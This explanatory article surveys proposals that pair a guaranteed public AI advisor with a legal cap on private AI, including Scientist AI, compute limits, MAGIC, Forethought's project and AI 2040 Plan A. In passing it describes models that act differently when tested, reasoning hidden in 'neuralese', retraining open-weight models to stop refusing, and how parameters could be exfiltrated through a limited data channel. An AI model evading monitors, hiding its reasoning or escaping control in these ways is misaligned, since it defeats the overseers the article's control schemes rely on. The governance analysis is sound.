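# A Public AI Advisor for Everyone, with a Legal Limit on Private AI Above It

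## What pairing a public AI advisor with a cap on private AI means

Pairing a public AI advisor with a cap on private AI would let everyone use an AI system as capable as the law allows, and would bar everyone, including companies and states, from building or running a better one. No country has adopted this arrangement, and proposals differ over who would build the public system, who would enforce the limit and whether anyone should be exempt from it.

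The public advisor is meant to reduce inequality, because very good advice on law, money or politics is worth most to people whose rivals cannot get it. Some researchers also expect AI systems beyond a certain capability to threaten everyone, including their owners, and the cap is meant to address that danger. People who want both measures add that equal access may not last if anyone is still free to build a better system.

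An *advisor* is an AI system that answers questions and gives advice but does not itself act in the world. It can give a tenant an opinion on whether a lease clause is enforceable, but the tenant writes any letter to the landlord. The *public baseline* is the capability of the best AI system that everyone may use. The *cap* is a legal limit on the capability of any AI system that anyone may build or run, or on the computing power used to reach that capability. The *private margin* is the capability that a company, state or individual holds above the public baseline.

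Suppose capability were a single number. Let B be the baseline, C the cap and K the capability of a company's best system, so that the company's margin is K − B. If everyone obeys the cap, K is at most C, and no margin can exceed C − B. The pure form of the pairing sets C equal to B, which leaves no company a margin. Real capability varies by field (a model can excel at mathematics and do badly at law), so a regulator would have to make this comparison field by field.

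Some baseline exists wherever a company runs a free chatbot, but the company can withdraw the chatbot or let it fall behind. The proposals would guarantee a baseline. A government could adopt the guarantee, a cap, both or neither, which gives four combinations.

| Guaranteed baseline | Cap | Case |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The market in late 2026: Google announces Gemini 4 Carbon before the public can use it |
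| Yes | No | A government pays for an advisor open to every resident and leaves commercial developers alone (hypothetical) |
| No | Yes | Governments order developers to stop building more capable systems and offer nothing in their place (hypothetical) |
| Yes | Yes | MAGIC, a proposed international project with the sole right to build above the limit; *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal that holds many developers to one limit |

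Thezvi's newsletter *AI #192* reported that Carbon led a new index of model quality and that outsiders might wait weeks to try it. Google would have that advantage to itself during those weeks. The cap-only row comes close to what Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, has asked for. According to CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he wants companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable systems. His appeal has no bill or treaty text behind it.

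### How answers become power

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the "Oracle AI", an AI whose only action in the world is answering questions, and reviewed ways its keepers might control it. They thought an oracle was probably safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous. Their concern was mostly the machine itself, which might have flawed goals and pursue them through its answers.

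Nick Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading-group post *Superintelligence 15* summarises his tenth chapter, which discusses oracles alongside genies, sovereigns and tools. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next, while a sovereign pursues broad aims on its own. The chapter also introduces a second danger, the oracle's operator. One reader's notes on the book, *From Superinelligence*, list an oracle as a source of great power that might give its operator a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2014) observed in a review that Bostrom only briefly mentions an operator using an oracle for her own benefit. That possibility matters more than the rest of the chapter for deciding who should have access to what.

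An advisor's answer has an effect only when somebody acts on it, and an organisation with ten thousand employees has plenty of people to do so. Suppose an intelligence service asks its advisor which flaws in a neighbouring country's power-grid software are still unrepaired. The advisor does not touch any computer, but the service's own staff can exploit the flaws. The answer is less useful if the neighbour can consult an equally good advisor, because its engineers can ask the same question and repair the flaws first.

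This is the best argument for a high public baseline, but it works only where defenders can use the same answer as attackers, and can use it in time. Equal access to instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, for example, would not help defenders stop an attack.

Equal access also leaves whoever runs the shared advisor in a special position. The operator can read the questions, choose which ones to leave unanswered and degrade the answers for some users without their noticing. The word "advisor" describes a way of using a model more than a kind of model. A programmer can turn an advisor into an agent with a short loop that asks it for the next step, carries out that step, reports the result and asks again. A law that permits only advisors therefore has to control what people attach to them.

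### Scientist AI as a candidate

Some designers want to build the restraint into the model itself. The most developed example is Scientist AI, a project of LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025. He and his co-authors first proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a non-agentic system, meaning one without goals of its own, that would help researchers and act as a check on other AI systems. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains their view that current models learn first by imitating human text and then from rewards for answers that users approve, and that either step may instil goals that nobody intended.

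Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system with three stages.

1. Software sorts the data. When a source asserts x, the record reads "this source claimed x", with the date and the author. Only direct measurements, executed computations and proofs enter as facts. Whether x is true becomes an unknown for the system to estimate.
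2. Training produces a Predictor, which takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from one's prior beliefs once one has taken all the data into account. Nothing in training rewards the Predictor for what happens after somebody reads its answer.
3. A guardrail decides whether to release the answer. The designers name a harmful event H. The Predictor estimates the probability of H if the answer goes out and if it does not, and the system stays silent when the log-odds of H would rise by a threshold α or more.

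Suppose that in the third stage the Predictor estimates the probability of H at 1 in 10,000 if the system withholds an answer and 1 in 1,000 if it releases it. The odds rise about tenfold, so the log-odds rise by about 2.3. The system withholds the answer if α is 2 and releases it if α is 3. Choosing α and defining H are also political decisions. The paper's examples of H include a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor, so a guardrail could in principle refuse to help anyone seize power, but someone has to decide what counts as such a concentration.

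The safety claim is that training yields a dangerous Predictor with probability at most C_bad × R_shell. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group of Predictors that fit the training objective about equally well. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The paper illustrates how small R_shell might be with a harm that needs 100 wrong safety judgments for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

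That figure depends on the errors being independent. If a single hidden cause produced them all together, the number would be meaningless, and Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem does not assume independence. The inequality follows in a few lines if C_bad exists, but neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues also have no finished algorithm for the sorting stage, and they leave most empirical testing to future work.

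Two further gaps matter especially for a public advisor. The guardrail judges answers one at a time, but many acceptable answers might add up to a large effect. The paper treats the absence of such a build-up as something to check or assume, which is a strong assumption with hundreds of millions of users. The paper also leaves deliberate misuse by humans outside its argument, and states that its guarantees do not stop anyone from making the Predictor part of an agent. The operator problem from Bostrom's chapter therefore remains even if every theorem holds.

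Nobody can consult Scientist AI yet. In February 2026 the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. LawZero (2026) then announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA, and by September the two governments had promised it up to 300 million dollars, according to Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*. The first working products should arrive in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring magazine piece of November 2026. They will first be used to monitor other companies' models and block risky actions. Advising the public would come later and would need extra software, because the Predictor returns probabilities and a tenant or a patient wants a recommendation.

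The other obstacle is scale. Bengio said at the launch that the watching system must be at least as smart as the agent it watches, and that donors, governments or laboratories would have to pay for training at the scale of the leading models (TRT World, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). A strict limit on training would restrict a public system of this kind as much as a private one, unless the law exempted it.

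### Four things a law could cap

**Training compute.** Developers train a model by running a long computation that adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes.

NVIDIA's H100 chip, from 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, and might sustain 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14, in a large cluster. At that rate, one chip performs about 2.4 × 10^20 operations a week, so reaching a limit of 10^26 FLOP would take about 413,000 chip-weeks. That is 40,000 chips running for a little over ten weeks, or 4,000 chips running for two years.

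This limit is attractive because an inspector can apply it before the model exists. The EU's AI Act already sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, though crossing it brings extra duties rather than a ban. The drawback is that FLOP measures only the computation used in training, and two developers can produce very different models with the same amount.

A training limit also does not restrict inference. A model with 500 billion active parameters needs roughly 10^12 operations to produce each word fragment, so the same 40,000 chips could in theory produce 16 million fragments a second. Memory slows them in practice, but a tenth of that rate would still sustain about 160,000 conversations at ten fragments a second each. A company whose model is no better than the public one can therefore have an advantage by running far more copies of it. Defining the private margin by quality alone would not capture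 this advantage.

**Measured capability.** A law could instead forbid any model that scores above a set level on agreed tests. This would limit capability directly, which is what people care about. But a developer has to build the model, or most of it, before anyone can test it, and somebody has to choose the tests. Bengio and colleagues also cite findings that some models detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so a model that scores low might still be capable.

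**Permitted uses.** The law can allow a model but ban certain uses of it, as the AI Act does with some forms of social scoring. A legislature worried about private power might forbid using models above the baseline for securities trading or election campaigns. Because the owner keeps the model, the rule is only as effective as the regulator's ability to see what happens inside the company.

**The gap between internal and public models.** Developers use their own models before releasing them, and sometimes without ever releasing them. This is called internal deployment. A law could require a developer to release a model within some number of weeks of first using it, or to stop using it. This would limit the gap, K − B, directly, which no training limit does. It would not limit how capable models become, since a developer could improve its internal and public models together as fast as it liked.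 It would also push developers to release models early, even dangerous ones. Someone who worries only about unequal access might accept this, but someone who worries about the capability itself would not.

### Where the baseline and the cap come apart

The pure pairing puts the baseline exactly at the cap. Most practical versions would not manage that, and some would not try.

Suppose the best public system scores 80 on some agreed scale and the law caps private systems at 100. Private developers could then lawfully lead by up to 20 points. The public system might lag because regulators want months of testing before releasing a system to everyone, or because the government can't afford to run the best model for the whole population. Whether a 20-point gap matters depends on the field and on how long the gap lasts.

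The operator may also keep the public system below the cap in chosen fields. Biology and computer intrusion are the obvious candidates because, as in the pathogen example, equal access there does not protect anyone. The operator might let the advisor score 80 in general but only 40 in virology. Vaccine laboratories would ask for an exemption, and whoever grants it would give them a 40-point advantage over the public in that field. The restriction also assumes that the public system runs on the operator's own servers. If it is an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download, people with the hardware can retrain it until it stops refusing requests.

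The gap is widest when the law exempts one institution from the cap that binds everyone else. MAGIC is the standard example. If it reaches 130 while companies stop at 100 and the public has 80, its directors hold a 50-point lead over the public, compared with at most 20 for any company, and the law protects them from rivals. Even if they pass the benefits on to everyone, they would still be the oracle's operators, a position Bostrom's chapter mentions only in passing.

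## One international project with the sole right to build above the limit

The argument for giving one institution a protected lead is that competition discourages safety checks. A developer that stops training to check its model falls behind those that carry on, so each has a reason to check less than it would like. If only one institution may build the most capable models, nobody overtakes it while it checks. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, call the disadvantage of caution a "safety tax" and expect a competitive market to favour developers who avoid it.

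Hausenloy and colleagues also think that testing finished models comes too late. A model can acquire dangerous abilities during training, and governments control the means of making a new biological weapon before anyone has made one. Overseers would have to monitor each large training run and be able to stop it. They conclude that this requires one facility and a ban on similar work everywhere else.

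A ban without exceptions would also end the race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would halt dangerous advances with no exempt project. Supporters of an exempt project want the medicines and scientific results that more capable systems might bring, and they expect people who are allowed to build such systems to come up with safer designs.

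In the Forethought research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill values a monopoly mainly because it would give the project more time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill thinks AI systems may at some point speed up AI research so much that progress becomes explosive, and that a project able to pause for even a few months during that period would be far safer. A monopoly could also make it easier for the project to hold back the most dangerous uses and guard its model. Among the things such a project needs, he lists a monopoly of at least a short duration just after political feasibility and just before ensuring that no single country ends up in control of superintelligence.

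Both arguments depend on the project actually having a monopoly, because a covert rival a few months behind would put it back in a race. They also depend on the directors using their lead to be careful, though having a lead does not force them to.

### How MAGIC would work

MAGIC's member states would protect its monopoly with a moratorium on large training runs anywhere else. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two thresholds. A training run that reaches the lower one would face closer monitoring, reporting duties and regular audits by the national government, and a run that reaches the higher one would be illegal by default. They give no figure for the lower threshold, but suggest that cloud companies should refuse any customer's run above 10^24 FLOP.

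At the rate assumed earlier for an H100 chip, 1,000 chips reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. The limit was low even when the paper appeared in October 2023. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times the limit. MAGIC would have stopped companies from training a new model on the scale of GPT-4, which the public could already use.

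Enforcement would begin with the cloud companies, which already track the size of training runs for ordinary business reasons. Later the members would keep a directory of advanced chips. They would also refuse chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that compute will become a poorer measure of capability as developers learn to do more with less, and they would lower the threshold over time. (Whether anyone could verify compliance is a separate problem.)

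MAGIC's researchers would start at roughly the level of GPT-4 and look for designs that matched existing models and that they could prove safe. They would move to more capable models slowly, and only after finding such designs. Nobody has yet produced such a proof for a general-purpose model, so a strict reading of this condition could keep the project at its starting point for years. People who fear the technology may welcome that, but the members would have given up their own frontier models and received very little in return.

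Security would be strict. Sensitive computers would have no internet connection, and scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for leaks. They could not take similar work elsewhere afterwards. The paper suggests Singapore as an example of a neutral site. Hausenloy and colleagues worry especially about discoveries that let a small model match a large one, because an outsider who learned the method could apply it to the largest models available.

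Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak and stayed secret from 1942 to 1946, as evidence that secrets can last. It is a poor example because, although the project kept the bomb secret from the American public, spies inside it passed information to the Soviet Union. Belfield describes Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship, as perhaps the most important of them. MAGIC would recruit internationally, and Hausenloy and colleagues admit that broad membership may conflict with security. They propose letting many countries join the moratorium but allowing few people into the most advanced research.

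Hausenloy and colleagues also admit that a single site could slow safety research, and they offer a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative. They give no voting rule and leave aside whether the scheme is politically feasible. They imagine the United States and a few other countries imposing national moratoria and then turning them into a treaty.

### Who would be able to use what it built

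The benefits would go to member states. Hausenloy and colleagues expect these to start with scientific results like those from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and perhaps new treatments for disease. Sharing a result with one more country costs almost nothing, so every member could have it. General-purpose systems would come later, if MAGIC judged them safe enough, and members that deployed them would have to share the profits fairly.

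The paper promises governments a share of results and profits, but it does not promise anyone a system to consult, such as one a tenant could ask about a lease. A government could spend its share on a public advisor but would not have to. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, would continue as before, and so would general models trained below the limit.

The security arrangements make public access even harder. A public advisor has to answer millions of people over the internet, but MAGIC's sensitive systems would be on computers isolated from it. The consortium could release a separate, probably weaker version, but it would decide how much weaker. Nothing would tie the public baseline B to the capability of MAGIC's best model.

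If an exempt project let everyone use its best model, B would rise above the cap C on private developers, which cannot happen in the pure pairing. The public would then have better advice than any company could build for itself. For someone who wants a high baseline, this is the best form the arrangement could take. But the project would need an obligation to serve the public, which MAGIC does not have.

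### Other versions of the exemption

Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation limits the exempt project as well. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10^25. The laboratory could therefore use up to 250 times as much training compute as the largest lawful private run. GPT-4 would fit just under the laboratory's limit. The treaty also provides for API access to systems judged safe, which would let people use a model without holding a copy of it.

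According to Scholefield and colleagues, Duncan Cass-Beggs and his co-authors use a similar structure with levels of risk in place of FLOP. An international laboratory would develop systems above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody would go above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls existed. A second limit of this kind reduces the lead that worried Bostrom's readers, since the law would no longer protect a project that kept pulling further ahead. It also gives up some of the benefits the project was meant to provide.

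*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) put the moratorium into treaty language (Scholefield and colleagues credit Akash Wasil as co-author). States would ban the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. They would also regulate systems above 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 chip reaches in 29 days. Applied literally, the ban on use would take GPT-4 away from people who already had it, so it would at first lower the public baseline.

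The treaty would also lead to an international agency that enforced the limit and researched powerful systems. The agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that human-level AI could be built and deployed safely. But the article that imposes the ban makes no exception for the agency, so it is unclear what its researchers could train. States would commit only to working in good faith towards sharing the benefits globally.

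Miotti and Bilge went on to write *A Narrow Path* (2024) with Dave Kasten and James Newport, for the campaign group ControlAI. The plan would first ban building superintelligence for about 20 years. It would also ban AI systems that substantially improve other AI systems, and systems that can escape human control. A joint international laboratory would come in the second phase and wide use of advanced AI in the third, so a public advisor better than today's would probably have to wait until then.

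Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, modelled on the programme that produced the F-35 fighter aircraft. The partnership would get the best chips first, and eventually perhaps all of them, and companies could buy them once it had moved on to the next generation. His version has no ban, so companies could lawfully train whatever their older chips allowed. In practice, this would be a cap with no fixed number that rose with each new generation of chips.

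Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. He ranks it first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostility between states and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and he acknowledges that going from perhaps four frontier projects to one would concentrate power further. The US government would probably make the final decisions, after consulting allies who could object or leave. He is more definite about access than Hausenloy and colleagues. Users in every participating country could reach the model through an API, or licensed organisations in each country could hold copies and offer access themselves, but China would not be a participant.

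Forethought offers the most detailed constitution. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would found the project, and other countries, including China, could join. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MAGIC would slow development from the start, whereas MacAskill would accept earlier AGI in exchange for a developer with enough of a lead to stop when it needs to. People who want a cap because they think capability itself is dangerous may well refuse that trade.

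In his plan, members could train above 10^27 FLOP only with the project's approval and under supervision. That limit is 1,000 times MAGIC's, and 100,000 H100 chips would take about nine and a half months to reach it. Countries outside the project that respected the limit and did not attack its members would receive some of the profits and could buy access to the models that the project chose to offer. The project would set the terms, and a resident of a country that could not or would not pay would have no right to use the models.

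MacAskill's voting rules give the United States 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. They reserve another 10% for countries in good standing, and new members can buy the remaining 23%. Most questions need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders together hold 67% of the votes, just enough to meet the first requirement.

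However, companies may buy non-voting shares. If they bought the whole 23% and the rules counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 shares out of 77, or 67.5%, enough to reach two-thirds by itself. The founders' agreement would be the only remaining check, and the draft treaty at the end of the note leaves it out. This may be an oversight, since MacAskill says he is sure many of his specifics are wrong, but it shows how easily a plan meant to prevent control by one country could allow it.

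### The middle powers' alternative

An international project does not need a monopoly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and co-signed by Bengio, addresses countries with strong researchers and some computing power but too little of either to keep up alone. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. These countries can depend on foreign models, which their owners may degrade or withdraw, or go without and fall behind.

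Abecassis and colleagues propose pooling computers, researchers and data, and giving members' firms guaranteed, cheap access to the resulting models. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold the technology, so it would spread more widely than if one country owned it.

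The blueprint bans nobody from building anything, so American and Chinese companies could stay ahead of the partnership, and the public baseline it produced might be good without being the best. According to the memo's chart, which is based on data from the research group Epoch AI, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States. The memo's plan relies on new European data centres and cheaper methods to narrow that gap. MAGIC's moratorium would make the partnership's first large training run illegal, so the two projects could not coexist.

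| Proposal | Who may build above the limit | Limit on everyone else | Who governs | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | The consortium | 10^24 FLOP, suggested | Member states; no voting rule | Member states share results and profits |
| Bilge's treaty | A joint laboratory, up to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | Treaty members | Users of systems judged safe, through an API |
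| Global compute cap (Miotti) | Unclear; an agency would research powerful systems | 10^24 FLOP | Treaty members and the agency | A promise to work on sharing benefits |
| *A Narrow Path* | Nobody, for superintelligence, for about 20 years; a joint laboratory does other research | Bans on specified kinds of AI | International oversight bodies | Left to the final phase |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | The partnership, through first claim on chips | Whatever older chips allow | The US government, consulting allies | Users in participating countries |
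| Forethought | The project, and others with its approval | 10^27 FLOP | Shareholding countries, 52% United States | Members, and countries in good standing that pay |
| Middle-power partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | Anyone | None | Member states | Members' firms, cheaply |

### The precedent of 1946

Governments once came close to negotiating an arrangement of this kind. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson for a policy on the international control of atomic energy. Most of the work was done by a panel of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, and much of the thinking came from one of its members, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The State Department published the result, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, that March.

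The consultants had concluded that a treaty against atomic bombs, enforced by inspectors, would fail. Generating power and making bombs required nearly the same mines, plants and reactors, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended to do with them, and each government would suspect the others of preparing to cheat.

The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant capable of producing material for bombs. Countries could do safer work under licence, such as making medical isotopes or generating power from fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or altered to make it difficult to use in a weapon. This monopoly made cheating easy to define, because a national uranium mine would be a violation whatever its purpose. MAGIC's moratorium has the same advantage, since an inspector who finds a very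 large training run elsewhere does not have to ask what the model is for.

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch had added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Once the control system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed that countries ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, before a control system was in place, and that the veto stay. On 30 December the Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

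The order of the steps was probably the largest obstacle. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and halt its own programme while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. It also expected Western countries to hold a majority in the Authority, which would own mines and plants inside the Soviet Union. Baruch's veto clause was easy for Gromyko to attack, but the other two objections apply equally to the original report.

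Neither government was waiting for the outcome. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, aided by information from Fuchs. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, and in August Truman signed a law that stopped the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, a wartime partner. Probably no wording would have produced an agreement in those months.

An AI project would face the same dispute over who must act first. Under MacAskill's plan, countries outside the project would stop frontier training in return for access, while a project in which the United States holds 52% continues towards superintelligence. Gromyko's complaint would apply to it almost unchanged. MAGIC is fairer in this respect, because every national and commercial project would stop at the same time, but the leading countries would have to give up their lead before they receive anything. An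 agreement would also have to satisfy more parties than in 1946. One government had the bomb then and no private business depended on it, whereas companies in at least two rival countries now have capable models and many millions of customers.

Supplies may be easier to control for AI than for nuclear weapons. Belfield notes that each of the internationally controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips have between one and three, mostly in the United States or allied countries. But such advantages can disappear quickly, as happened in the 1940s. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good uranium. It found ore in Eastern Europe and Central Asia and built a bomb in four years.

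The bargain could also be more attractive than Baruch's. Civilian atomic power was still years away in 1946, so the Authority would have had little to offer at once. An AI project could let people in member countries use its model from the day the treaty took effect, without giving them a copy. That would give countries a reason to sign, but it would also make them dependent on a service the project could switch off, a dependence that Abecassis and colleagues want the middle powers to avoid.

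A fixed limit would work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons. Better bomb designs reduced the amount of plutonium a weapon needed, but physics kept that amount within a fairly narrow range, and nobody could make a bomb without the material. The compute needed to reach a given AI capability keeps falling, so the authority would have to tighten its limit repeatedly and apply it to smaller and smaller developers.

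A seizure would also leave other countries less time to respond. The 1946 consultants wanted to spread the Authority's plants among many countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have plants of their own and time to act. A government that seized a data centre with a working model inside could start using the model within hours. MacAskill's proposal has two defences against this: switches that let the leaders of any founding country shut the data centres down, and an encrypted model whose parts the founders hold separately. His draft treaty text contains neither, and it places half of the project's computing power in the United States.

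## Many developers, all held to one limit

An exempt project puts the most capable model in one place, where one government might seize it. Other proposals would let many companies in several countries keep building, hold them all to the same limit without exemption, and raise that limit as the companies show that they can control what they have built. If a government took over one company, the others would still have models as good as the captured one.

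The most detailed plan of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its publication on 9 July 2026 and described the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, as the group behind a 2025 report that predicted dire outcomes from AI. *AI 2040* is a recommendation in the form of a story. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors describe what they think would happen in the years to 2040 if the United States chose well and other countries pursued their own interests. They regard the consequences in the story as predictions, but base them on their own modelling, conversations with experts and tabletop exercises.

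### How the limit would rise

In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. Large-scale AI research stops for about six months, then resumes with every company under one limit on capability. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the two governments would raise this "moving capabilities ceiling" at the same time and rate. Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models, but only from data centres that both governments could monitor. Dozens of other companies would catch up with them.

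In the mid-2030s the limit stops rising. By then the best models have reached a level the plan calls "top-expert-dominating AI", which Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describe as like humans but cheaper and faster. Companies run enormous numbers of these models, but nobody is allowed to build a much better one until about 2040, when the story moves on to superintelligence.

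The choice of level depends on how developers would keep the models safe. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main safeguard up to that point is control. The models stay inside guarded data centres, AI systems from other companies and countries watch what they do, and testers look for ways out before a model finds them. Control could work even on a model with bad goals, but not on a system far more capable than its guards, so before going further developers would have to show that the system's own goals were trustworthy. They would spend the late 2030s using their expert-level models to learn how to do this. The year 2040 is mostly a convenient date for the story, and Alexander would wait until 2100 if the work took that long.

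A limit that rises only when somebody has shown that the next step is safe might not rise for decades. The AI Futures Project thinks that would be dangerous too, because the agreement might collapse before then. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear arms lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Plan A needs its agreement to last from 2029 to 2040, which is far longer than the Iran deal lasted but much shorter than the START treaties did.

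Covert projects set another deadline. Astral Codex Ten gives the AI Futures Project's estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a government secretly using those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. The compute needed for a dangerous model would also keep falling until nobody could enforce the limit. The schedule depends on these estimates, because if a covert project needed only six years, it would succeed while the law-abiding companies were still holding at expert level.

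The unofficial *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the plan's authors as saying they would prefer a complete halt, which they call Plan S, if they expected the agreement to be stable and thought more capable models would add little to safety research. They are uncertain about both, but think a halt could plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so.

No formula in Plan A determines when the limit rises. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results with a model that learns on the job from small amounts of data. Safety arguments at that time depend on testing a model before release, and a model that keeps learning could acquire new abilities after the tests. Chinese regulators see no problem, American regulators want a ban, and the dispute reaches the US president and Xi Jinping, who shout at each other and eventually agree to ban the method in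 both countries. A critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, quotes the episode as evidence that the plan has no procedure for making decisions. A co-author replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and thought they had got it right. But if the limit is to rise as safety is shown, somebody has to judge what counts as showing it, and in Plan A that would be whichever governments had the most bargaining power at the time.

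### Published research and closed models

Companies under a common limit could still race to find better methods in secret. Plan A's remedy is "total research transparency", which the supplement *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* explains in detail.

Companies would run two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres would run approved models for chatbots, robots and most other commercial work. Anybody could send them requests, but only the models' answers could leave. R&D data centres would hold the training runs and experiments, and American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices would record everything. A model's parameters and some of its training data would go into a database that no human could read. Code, prompts and the models' written reasoning would go into a second database, and material from it would become public when anyone asked for it.

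To stop people smuggling out a model's parameters, an R&D data centre could send out only about one megabyte a second, and people would bid for that capacity at auction. This limit is a weak barrier by itself, because a thief using the whole channel could send out a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, in under 12 days. Astral Codex Ten says the theft would take decades, which is right if the thief has to hide the data among other traffic and can use only a thousandth of the channel (about 32 years), or if models become much larger. Everything sent out would also go into a free public database, so the main protection is that somebody might notice the stolen data there.

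Publishing methods would help slower companies catch up, and the slow pace would give them time to do it. Publishing should also reduce the incentive to take risks. Current models often write out their reasoning in words people can read, and many researchers want to keep it that way because it makes dangerous plans easier to spot. A company might get better results by letting a model reason in a form nobody can read, which researchers call "neuralese". Today each company has to worry that a rival will try it. Under Plan A, rivals would see the attempt as it happened and could copy whatever worked, so the company would give up readable reasoning for an advantage it could not keep.

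This assumes that others can copy a new method quickly. A company would still have good reason to look for new methods if it could use each one for six months before anyone else got it working at scale. Published descriptions may also not be enough to copy a method, since some progress comes from large datasets and other material that the plan would not release.

The AI Futures Project also accepts that publication would help covert projects. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives a very rough guess that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% if researchers work behind a security boundary and release only edited reports, and 14% if the researchers themselves cannot leave. The project still prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects, and outside experts can criticise a safety argument only if they can see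 it. To limit the damage, it would have regulators discourage new algorithmic discoveries.

Safety research could also suffer, because a company might avoid testing its models for embarrassing behaviour if it could not keep the results private.

### What the public could use under Plan A

Continued consumer access to frontier AI is one of the conditions that the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* sets for every version of the plan. The reason it gives is that people learn more about a model by using it than by reading its test results. This is a stronger commitment than MAGIC's, which shares results among governments. But the access would come through competing companies, and the condition guarantees that people can reach the models without guaranteeing that they can afford them. (The plan would also pay citizens a dividend, some of which they could spend on AI.)

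The public baseline would still be below the cap. According to the critical post, an international Consortium in the scenario decides that publicly released AIs "should be bad at AI research". Models that are good at it would run only in the R&D data centres, under tighter controls. A start-up trying to build a rival model would certainly notice the difference, though a tenant asking about her lease might never do so.

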